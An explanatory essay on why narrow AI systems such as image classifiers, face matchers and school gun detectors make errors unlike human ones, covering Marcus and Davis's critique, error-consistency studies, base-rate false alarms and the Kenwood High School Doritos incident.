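# Why narrow AI systems make errors no person would make

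## What are narrow AI systems, and why are they called unreliable?

A narrow AI system is a computer system built and trained for one task, such as tagging photographs, reading X-rays, translating text or playing the board game Go. Many of these systems are right most of the time but occasionally make mistakes that people find absurd. In 2014, for example, a group at Google presented a program that writes captions for photographs. It was impressive on the whole, but it described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) remarked that no healthy person would confuse the two. He also mentioned a British police program that had trouble telling nudes from sand dunes.

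"Narrow" describes the range of tasks an AI system can do, not how well it does them. AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players, is narrow because it can only play Go. By contrast, engineers train general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, on broad data, and people use them for many tasks.

### How a network learns one task

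Most of these narrow systems use deep learning, a statistical technique that sorts inputs into categories with a neural network. A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that represent the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. These pass through several hidden layers of simple units, and each output unit then gives a score for one possible answer. Every connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight.

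Marcus explains training with handwritten digits. Engineers collect many images and attach to each a label with the correct answer: this one is a 2, that one a 3. Write $f_w(x)$ for the network's output on an image $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a single image, which is large when the output and the label $y$ disagree. Training looks for weights that make the average penalty over the $n$ training examples small:

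$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This average is the loss. A procedure called back-propagation calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The computer then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times. No one specifies what makes a 2 a 2. The average covers only the training examples, so training doesn't directly penalise wrong answers to kinds of input that those examples leave out.

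The network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million weights, or adjustable numbers. Its makers trained it on roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories, so it had about sixty weights per photograph. A network of that size has room to memorise many of its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will classify new photographs correctly.

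### What a test score measures

Before training a network, engineers set aside some of their examples to test whether it has learned more than the examples it trains on. The examples set aside are called the test set, and papers and product pages report the share the network gets right as its score. This is an in-distribution test because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples.

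Such a score can be precise. If a network gets 95% of 10,000 test photographs right, sampling theory puts its true accuracy within about half a percentage point of that. But the theory assumes that future photographs will be collected in the same way from the same source, and the score doesn't measure accuracy on photographs from anywhere else. In a passage from their book that appears in The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis compare such a score to a manufacturer's promise that a car engine works 95% of the time, with no mention of the temperatures at which it is safe to run.

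Marcus demonstrated the difficulty in 1997 by training small networks to copy a number from input to output. He entered each number in binary, with one input unit per digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training numbers were even. The networks learned to copy them and could also copy some even numbers not used in training, such as 6 and 14. But they failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

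The error comes from the training set-up. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had to stay off in every training example. The rules "copy all the digits" and "copy all the digits except the last, and put 0 there" therefore have the same loss on even numbers and the same score on a test set of even numbers. Only an out-of-distribution test, one whose examples differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish the two rules. Here, the odd numbers were that test.

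The networks arguably did nothing wrong, since the even numbers gave them no reason to prefer one rule to the other. But a person would have picked the first rule without hesitation, and Marcus was interested in that difference. Adding units and layers did not remove it. These were toy networks, with at most three layers in the basic design, and the experiment doesn't show how often a large modern system would make the same choice.

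Outside the laboratory, a system may meet data that differs from the data it learned from, without any warning. This difference is called distribution shift. Marcus and Davis gave two examples in an interview, InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*. A self-driving car trained in one city may do badly in another, and a program that learned to read black letters on white may do badly with white letters on black. People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, but Marcus and Davis stress that these systems do worse after changes a person would hardly think of as changes.

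The shift can also happen after training, when the world changes. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. It was not a deep learning system, but Marcus uses it as a warning about any method that relies on past patterns continuing.

A system is brittle when a small change in its environment makes it fail sharply. In 2017 a team at the company Vicarious tested this on A3C, a more efficient successor to the DeepMind network that had matched or beaten human experts at many Atari games. In one of these games, Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A3C had played the standard game very well, but it played badly once the team changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. The same paper presented a rival method from Vicarious,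 which is a reason for some caution. Still, the result is evidence that the program did not understand what a paddle or a wall is.

### The charge in *Rebooting AI*

Marcus and Davis based a general criticism on observations like these in *Rebooting AI*, a book for general readers published in September 2019. Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who specialises in common-sense reasoning. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology there, had sold one machine learning company to Uber and was by then running another, Robust.AI, which aimed to build better software for robots. He knew the field from experience, and he also had a commercial interest in the claim that it needed a new approach.

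They sum up deep learning as greedy, opaque and brittle. Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained these words, and a fourth, "shallow", in a joint interview, Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*.

Marcus calls the technique "greedy" because it needs enormous numbers of examples. It translates well between English and French because the Canadian parliament has left a vast record in both languages, but it has few examples to learn from when a pair of languages lacks such a record. People can learn from far less. In his 2018 essay, Marcus invents the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 and under 21, and anyone who reads that definition once can say whether they have one.

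"Opaque" means that nobody can tell by inspecting a network why it gave a particular answer. In an ordinary program, a programmer can look up a variable by name, but a network has millions of weights identified only by position, so when its output is wrong there is no faulty line to correct. Marcus, however, told The Economist that the main problem with current AI is that it is not trustworthy enough, and that explanations would mostly help engineers find mistakes.

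Brittleness matters more when the stakes are higher. According to the same excerpt in The Economist, software that tags people in holiday photographs can be right 90 percent of the time and do no harm, but police searching surveillance pictures for a suspect need something much better.

All three adjectives reflect the claim that deep learning picks up which things tend to go together but never why, so it has nothing to fall back on when they stop going together. Marcus suggests that a network might learn to recognise elephants by their wrinkled skin and miss the significance of the trunk. Mastering one task also doesn't give a system a wider understanding. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021), Marcus and Davis point out that AlphaGo has no idea what a stone or a board is, and that its makers would have to retrain it from scratch to play on a rectangular board. Go suits such a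 system unusually well. In the *Gary Marcus* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Marcus said that the rules of Go have not changed in 2,500 years and there are only 361 points on which to place a stone, whereas the next sentence in a book could be anything.

The book criticizes narrow AI systems on four points. They rely on correlation to learn, and their data can never cover everything that may happen in the world. Their language programs match words without working out what a sentence means. Their perception of the physical world is also limited, since a robot may label the objects in a room correctly without grasping how they relate to one another.

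In a newspaper essay, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) argue that AI needs more than improvement at what it already does. They want systems with a built-in grasp of time, space and causality. Part of their evidence is a test of Amazon's face recognition system, which compared the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and reported 28 matches, all of them false. The error rate seems very high when counted by member, at about one in nineteen, but very low when counted by pair of faces, at about two in a million. People also mistake one face for another, so the test is better evidence that such a system can be unsafe to rely on than that it makes errors no person would make.

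Davide Aversa, in *Marginalia*, a series of notes on his reading, shares Marcus and Davis's doubts about deep learning but does not accept their conclusion that the field is on the wrong path. He thinks its mistake is to ignore all the other paths. He also argues that the internal structure they find missing may form inside a network during training, without anyone designing it.

### An older complaint

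Much of this is older than deep learning. Marcus recalls the Lighthill report of 1973, a British review which suggested that AI was too brittle, narrow and superficial for practical use, and which helped bring on a collapse in funding. Engineers built the expert systems that later became popular by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. Such a program has no training set, but it has a similar limit, because it can give a foolish answer or none in a case the rule-writers did not foresee. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat blamed a lack of common sense. Leslie's *WISE UP, DUMB MACHINE* reports his view that computers understand less about the world than a ten-year-old does, don't even know that parents are older than their children, and stumble over anomalous data.

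Early neural networks drew the same criticism. In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince discussed a network that produced past tenses of English verbs. It gave "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Children make plenty of mistakes with verbs, but Marcus notes that they rarely if ever make mistakes like these.

If written rules and learned weights both fail at the limits of what their builders supplied, deep learning cannot fully explain why narrow systems are unreliable. Marcus and Davis, like Lenat, argue that both kinds of system lack background knowledge of the world. A sceptic might say instead that any system built for a single task will eventually encounter something outside that task, however much background knowledge it contains. The two explanations call for different remedies.

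Marcus's 2018 essay is the direct forerunner of the book. It lists ten concerns about deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity, its poor handling of cause and effect and its assumption of a stable world. Marcus regards many of them as extensions of one fundamental problem, the failure to generalise beyond the training examples. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens the essay to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critical survey of a much earlier generation of AI, but the essay is milder than the comparison suggests. Marcus finds nothing wrong with the mathematics, says that deep learning excels when data are plentiful and the test closely resembles the training, and wants to keep it as one tool among several. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has supported his central point. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) quotes Bengio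 as writing that current methods "seem weak" when they have to generalise beyond the training distribution.

That weakness is generally accepted, but the larger claim still has to be tested. Much of Marcus and Davis's evidence for it consists of striking failures. These prove that such errors happen, but not how often, or whether people doing the same job would make comparable ones. They also don't distinguish design faults from problems caused by too little data or careless testing, which ordinary engineering might fix.

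The thesis also predates today's general-purpose models. GPT-3, the language model that first made them widely known, appeared the year after the book. Marcus maintained that nothing essential had changed, and in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) he still called generalisation beyond the training data the core problem. Some of his earlier remarks are now out of date. In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. General-purpose models built with deep learning now routinely answer such questions. Their training data include so much of what people have written that it is hard to say which questions lie outside them. It is much easier to say what lies outside the training data of a system that reads chest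 X-rays or looks for guns on camera, so Marcus's claim is easier to check for those systems.

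## Do these systems make errors that no person would make?

The claim that a machine makes errors no person would make is partly a claim about people. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a healthy adult won't mistake a parking sign for a refrigerator, but most of the failures that critics cite are less clear-cut. Some people might well have made the same false matches between members of Congress and arrest photographs, and the only way to find out is to show people the same pairs.

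### A definition with people in it

In 2022 the computer scientists Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar proposed a formal definition of non-human error. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, illustrates it with overlapping shapes. Let $M$ be the set of test items that a system gets wrong, and $H$ the set that people get wrong. The non-human errors are the items in $M$ that are not in $H$:

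$$N = M \setminus H$$

Items in both sets are shared errors, and items in $H$ alone are errors that only people make. One of her examples comes from an image classifier that sorts photographs of cats and dogs by breed. It labeled a Chihuahua as an Abyssinian cat with 46% confidence, and a Bengal cat as a Chihuahua with only 21% confidence, barely above its second-ranked label.

Without $H$, the label depends on what an observer finds absurd. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, label every confusion of a cat with a dog as non-human, which seems reasonable. But they give the same label to calling a malignant skin lesion benign, and they concede that people make some of those errors too.

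The definition also doesn't specify who counts as "people." A tired volunteer, a panel of three and a specialist would each produce a different $H$. If a non-human error is one that a person doing the same task would hardly ever make, the question becomes how often people also err on the items that the system got wrong.

The distinction matters because, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, some errors are more informative than others. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI system that is right in 990, and the two disagree about a patient. Judging by error counts alone, we should believe the AI system. Against this, they cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of Roger, an imaginary man who sorts photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After a mistake like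 that, it is hard to believe that Roger knew what a cube was even when he was right.

The example is more convincing about what Roger knows than about how to use his answers. If the next photographs resemble those on which he earned his record, that record is still the best guide to how he will do. The hippopotamus example is a reason to doubt that he will do as well on other kinds of photographs.

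### How to measure shared failures

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a machine fails as people do, because a machine and a person can be equally accurate but fail on entirely different items. Researchers therefore measure error consistency, which compares the two item by item. The measure starts from the observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, which is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong.

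Some of that agreement is due to chance. Suppose the judges have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent. They are both right with probability $p_1p_2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so the expected agreement is

$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

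$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Two judges who each get 90 pictures out of 100 right have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 82 pictures, $\kappa$ is 0, and they share only one error. If they agree on 94 with the same accuracy, $\kappa$ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. They then share seven errors, and each misses three more pictures that the other gets right. A negative $\kappa$ would mean that each judge tends to succeed where the other fails.

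The measure doesn't depend on which wrong answer each judge gave. If a person labels a blurred cat a fox and a network labels it a lorry, the item counts as agreement because both were wrong. A low $\kappa$ shows that different items are hard for the two judges, but not that one of them makes absurd mistakes.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high $\kappa$ can be. If a person gets 75% of a set of pictures right and a network gets 54%, they must disagree on at least 21% of them. The observed agreement then can't exceed 0.79, and with an expected agreement of 0.52, the highest possible $\kappa$ is about 0.56.

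### The first comparison of people and image networks

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted this measure from the social sciences, which use it to check agreement between human raters. They applied it to image recognition, using people's answers from earlier experiments. In those experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The researchers ran the same pictures through 16 networks trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the breakthrough of 2012.

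In the largest experiment, ten people each judged 1,280 pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. The value of $\kappa$ averaged 0.331 between two people, but it was only slightly above chance, at 0.068, between people and the widely used network ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of rising accuracy had not made networks' errors more like people's. A network modelled on the primate visual system did no better, at 0.066.

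People and networks are especially unlikely to agree on these pictures, which deliberately set outline against texture, because networks of this kind rely on texture more than people do. But agreement was also close to zero on plain line drawings, which have hardly any texture. On black silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet scores did make errors more like people's. The trend was reversed on ordinary colour photographs, but this is weak evidence because there were only two viewers, and both people and networks got about 96% of the photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare.

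The researchers were surprised by how closely the networks resembled one another. On the line drawings, $\kappa$ reached 0.793 between a network with 121 layers and one with 18, even though the two also differ in how their layers are connected. In all three experiments with altered pictures, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. A second network of this kind is therefore a poor check on the first, since it will probably get the same pictures wrong.

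Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. Judges who follow the same strategy should fail on the same items, so a $\kappa$ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy. A high $\kappa$ would not prove that they share one, because different strategies can fail on the same items. All these networks date from the 2010s, so their scores are now a historical baseline.

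### A scale of difficulty based on people

Results like these depend on which distortions the experimenters choose and how strongly they apply them. The width of a blur and the percentage of contrast lost have no common unit. If a network agrees with people under only one of these distortions, the reason may simply be that one set of pictures was harder.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with this by measuring difficulty by how accurate people were. They used existing results from 65 conditions, each with four people and one type of distortion at one strength. The distortions included blurring, filters that leave only fine detail, reduced contrast, random noise and pictures redrawn in another style.

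Their score first converts each accuracy $a$ into a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. It then compares the average logit on distorted pictures, $\bar l_d$, with the average on undistorted ones, $\bar l_{ud}$, and divides by the spread $s_{ud}$ of people's logits on the undistorted pictures:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

As an invented example, suppose people get 95% of the clear pictures right and 80% of the blurred ones, and the spread is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 1.39, so $\Delta$ is about −3.1. Any other distortion with the same score shifts people equally far from their normal performance, however different the pictures look.

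In all but 7 of the 65 conditions, people's accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy on undistorted pictures. A statistical procedure then sorted the scores into four groups of increasing difficulty, called reference, near, far and extreme. The reference group contains the undistorted pictures and those with hardly any loss of accuracy, while in the extreme group people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of their ranking of models, because it is pointless to compare a machine's errors with people's on pictures that people can't recognise at all. Earlier studies that averaged over every strength of a distortion had included such pictures.

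The grouping also fits the pattern of human mistakes, which depended more on how hard a condition was than on the type of distortion. Under mild distortion, people tended to get the same pictures wrong. As the distortion grew stronger, their mistakes overlapped less.

Besides error consistency, the researchers measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two judges give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This partly corrects the weakness in $\kappa$, because the wrong answers "fox" and "lorry" no longer count as agreement.

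The study compared people with three families of models. Convolutional networks, the older type that Geirhos and colleagues had tested, scan an image for small local patterns and combine these layer by layer. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and calculate how strongly each patch should influence the others. Vision-language models learn from pictures and their captions. Those tested were versions of CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022).

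On clear pictures, the models were usually more accurate than people. But people's errors matched those of other people more closely than those of almost any model, even when the distortion was mild. The researchers ranked the models by dividing each one's agreement with people by the agreement among people in the same condition, then averaging the results. No model's average came close to the human level.

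The ranking of model families by how close they were to people changed as the task got harder. Vision-language models were among the closest throughout. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were closer than vision transformers, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, the transformers caught up with the vision-language models, and convolutional networks fell behind. With strong blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people dropped almost to zero.

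A buyer who tested a convolutional network on slightly degraded pictures would therefore be falsely reassured about how it fails on badly degraded ones. The transformers' accuracy would also mislead a buyer, because they still make errors on pictures that people find easy. Captions may help because they describe what things are and how they relate, though the study can't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training.

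Some of the results count against the idea that the models' errors are wholly alien. Under mild distortion, several models came near the human level of misclassification agreement. They failed on different pictures from people, but when a person and a model both missed a picture, they often gave the same wrong answer. Four people per condition is also a small sample for estimating how much people agree. The vision-language models are old by 2026 standards, so the study provides little evidence about how the newest general-purpose models fail.

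### Faces that only a machine confuses

Error consistency sums up a whole test in one number. To apply the definition of non-human error directly, researchers have to check how people do on the items that a system got wrong. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) does this for the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

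The study used two networks, IR50 and LightCNN, which their makers had trained on the same collection of about 10 million images of 100,000 people. The networks compared 5,460 pairs of photographs from a different collection, balanced by gender and by three ethnic labels. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

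| Which network was wrong | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only IR50 | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Only LightCNN | 55 | 77 | 132 |
| Both networks | 33 | 104 | 137 |
| At least one network | 126 | 237 | 363 |

The researchers showed people all 363 pairs that at least one network had got wrong, along with 180 that both networks had got right. The analysis covers 162 participants recruited online. Three people, one identifying as White, one as Black and one as Asian, judged each pair on a five-point scale from "No" to "Yes". If the average of the three answers was wrong, the pair counted as a human error.

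People made six errors on the 126 false positives, or 4.8%, and none on the 90 pairs of different people that the networks had also told apart. They did much worse on pairs showing the same person, wrongly taking about 30% of these for two different people. Those errors were concentrated on the pairs that the networks had also missed. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues therefore describe the false positives as "non-human-like". The false negatives look more like a difficulty that people and machines share.

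They also suggest why people do so well on different faces. Participants were less confident when two faces seemed alike in gender expression and ethnic appearance, and more confident in ruling out a match when the faces differed in these respects. The networks had sometimes matched such differing faces anyway. False positives are also the more dangerous error in police work. A false match led to the January 2020 arrest of Robert Williams, the first person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested because of face recognition.

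The 4.8% figure should be interpreted with care. People who are inclined to answer "different" will make few false positives regardless of skill, and these participants did miss many true matches. Averaging three answers also hides individual mistakes. On the pairs the networks got wrong, the participants agreed with one another no better than chance. The number of the networks' false positives also depends on where the engineers set the threshold for a match. This study used a neutral setting, and a stricter one would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so other systems may make different errors.

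### Are the comparisons fair?

A sceptic can reply that people also make odd errors, including some that a simple program would not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. People still see a difference after measuring the lines, while a program that counts pixels gets the answer right every time.

Similarly, in the face study, White participants were wrong on 10% of pairs labelled White and 45% of pairs labelled Black. Black participants were wrong on 4% of pairs labelled Black and 55% of pairs labelled White. Asian participants did not show the same advantage with their own group. The networks' error rates were between 7% and 9% for all three labels. Comparing the groups of people with one another is safer than comparing them with the networks, because at least one network had already got most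 of the pairs that people saw wrong. Still, a difference of that size between groups is a serious weakness that these networks didn't have.

An early comparison found that an AI system and people tended to make different kinds of errors. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the report on an annual contest, examined about 100 errors by GoogLeNet, Google's image network, and about 75 by human annotators. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors came from very small or thin objects, while none of the human errors did. But 37% of the human errors came from confusing closely related categories, such as the collection's more than 120 kinds of dog, against 7% of GoogLeNet's. The comparison was arguably unfair to the people, who had only 13 example pictures of each category to consult, while a network trained on ImageNet learns from about a thousand.

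Other comparisons are unfair to the machines, because some of the errors counted against a network are faults in the test. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a program that sorts a network's errors into six types. The two mildest arise when the definitions of two categories overlap, or when a picture contains several objects and the answer key lists only one. In the second case, a network that correctly names another object is marked wrong. When an error fits several types, the program picks the mildest, so it tends to undercount serious errors.

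Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished between what someone knows and what they manage to show. A child who fails a test may lack the concept or may have misunderstood the question. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone asks for the same caution in judging machines. People and networks differ in what they can take in. The human eye sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze and can't register very small changes in brightness, whereas a network receives every pixel at full precision. When a change too faint for people to see alters a network's answer, the person and the network have not really received the same picture. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, or people machine limits, before drawing conclusions about what either lacks.

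Some errors that look like strange beliefs may also be forced choices, because most image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, even when none fits well. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, and can call a patch of static "static". A classifier that lacks these options must still rank some label first, as when the Bengal cat was labelled a Chihuahua with 21% confidence.

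Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou tested this idea in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system go wrong. The study included pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label, usually from a short list. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. The patterns evidently share something with the objects that people can find when they look for it.

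Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own. They found that the agreement was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and that it depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose. For some standard ways of making such images, they found no agreement.

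Guessing a machine's mistake is different from making it. Someone told that a machine labelled a striped pattern as either a school bus or a guitar may well guess the bus, but would never mistake the pattern for a school bus. Zhou and Firestone's results bear on why the machine gave that label and make its errors less mysterious, but they don't place those errors in the set $H$.

Firestone's criticism applies more strongly to the studies of error consistency. In the 2020 comparison, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so some of their errors came from haste. Hurried people probably miss many of the same pictures, which would raise their agreement with each other but not with a network that had no time limit. The criticism applies less to the face study, because the people and the networks did the same task with the same pairs. But that study lacks a matching sample of pairs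 that people got wrong, which would show how often a machine can correct a person.

### What is left of the phrase

The claim that no person would make these errors is too strong if taken literally. People made six of the 126 false matches in the face study, even with three answers averaged for each pair, and models misled by a distorted picture often give the same wrong answer a person would. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that people would hardly ever make certain kinds of these errors. False matches between faces are the clearest measured case.

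The share of a system's errors that count as errors no person would make depends heavily on how that phrase is read. If it covers only the kind of error that people hardly ever make, the 126 false positives qualify, about a third of the 363 errors in the face study. If it covers every item that the machine got wrong and people got right, as in the formal definition, the share is at least about 70%. People erred on roughly 98 of the 327 pairs showing the same person, so even if the networks also missed all of those, people judged at least 139 of the networks' 237 false negatives correctly. Many of the false negatives that people judged correctly show faces that are hard for everyone, and a different three participants might have got them wrong.

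The picture studies support a different claim, that most of the items a network gets wrong are ones people get right. This means someone supervising such a system can't predict where it will fail from their own sense of what is difficult, though it doesn't show how absurd each error is.

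## How can a system that is usually right fail without warning?

A supervisor who can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult can look for warnings elsewhere, but each of the other sources gives less warning than one would expect. The supervisor might use the system's accuracy to judge how far to trust an alarm, its stated confidence to pick out doubtful cases, and its test score to predict how well it will work in new conditions. If those fail, an engineer might look inside the network to try to see how it arrived at an answer.

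### Most alarms for a rare event are false

In an invented example, a school system's cameras pick out 1,000,000 objects, one of which is a gun. The detector catches 95% of guns and wrongly flags only 1 harmless object in 10,000, so it is right about 99.99% of the time. But with 999,999 harmless objects, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one true alarm, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

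The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing to be detected is among all the cases examined. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of guns the detector catches and $f$ for the share of harmless objects it flags. The chance that an alarm is true is then

$$P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

which here is about 0.0094. The same rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a gun by $s/f$, which for this detector is 9,500. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at one to a million, and multiplying them by 9,500 only brings them to about 1 to 105.

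At a firing range, where perhaps one object in 100 is a gun, the same detector would raise 9,500 true alarms and 99 false ones per million objects. On a test set with equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, practically every alarm would be true. An engineer who saw only that test would have no way to tell how many of the school's alarms would be false.

A human guard with the same two error rates would raise false alarms in the same proportion, so this is not a flaw of neural networks. Nobody asks a guard to judge every object on thousands of cameras all day, but narrow systems are cheap enough to use on that scale, so they run into the problem.

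### Gun detectors in schools

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have used a gun detector from the company Omnilert since 2023. The state's Inspector General for Education investigated the system in 2025 and found that fewer than 1% of its thousands of alerts required staff to call the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. A later lawsuit cites the inspector general as finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The two claims are close but not identical, since an alert could correctly detect a gun on an officer's belt without requiring a call to the police.

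The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. That is one side's claim, though it fits with "thousands" of alerts over about two years. The district has counted over 7,000 cameras and the inspector general 9,500. If the lawyer is right, each camera raises a false alarm about once every two years on average, which sounds excellent, but staff would still see a dozen false alarms a day.

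Low base rates aren't always the only reason for a detector's false alarms, however. In the neighbouring city of Baltimore, 27 high schools use entrance scanners from another company, Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 daily entries trigger an alert, nearly always because of things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. Even if they caught every weapon, an alert would be very weak evidence of one, multiplying the odds by only about 3.3 (1/0.3). School officials think the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, which is consistent with the figures, but so is the possibility that hardly anyone had meant to bring one.

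### What happened at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were sitting outside the county's Kenwood High School, waiting for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. Shortly before 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, though accounts differ on whether the bag or his hand triggered the alert. The alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the students' complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

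Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04, and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's rules, the cancellation should have ended the matter, since principals receive alerts only for information. But at 7:17 Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23.

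The complaint adds that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of Allen and that at least six police cars came. It says officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun.

The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the district says she didn't know about it. The inspector general's findings support the district on this point. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, and the investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation text. But the investigators could not confirm the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person, because it supplied no attendance records.

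Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, reports that the four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and possibly others in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. They allege unreasonable search, false imprisonment and negligence, and no court has yet ruled on these claims. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was truly sorry for what the students went through. It said it designed the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

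Omnilert's reasoning is sound but incomplete. A detector that must not miss guns needs a low threshold, which means more false alarms. But the software's mistake at Kenwood was harmless while people treated the alert as something to check, and became dangerous when one person took it as confirmation of a gun.

It is less clear that this was an error no person would make. Omnilert's spokesman said at the time that the image closely resembled a gun (The Baltimore Banner, *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*), and the company's reviewers had let it through. The officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of chips, according to the complaint. So did Allen when an officer showed him the picture. Whether the item belongs in $H$, the set of things people get wrong, therefore depends on which people judge it. The reviewers may also have been primed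 to see a gun, because they only see pictures the software has already flagged.

The same doubt applies to another well-known case. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because a detector from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes has analysts who check each alert before it goes out, and Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed too. The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been pretending the clarinet was one.

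ZeroEyes has published little about how often its alerts are wrong. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the company said it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but without the number of false alarms and missed guns, that total doesn't help anyone judge whether the next alert is right.

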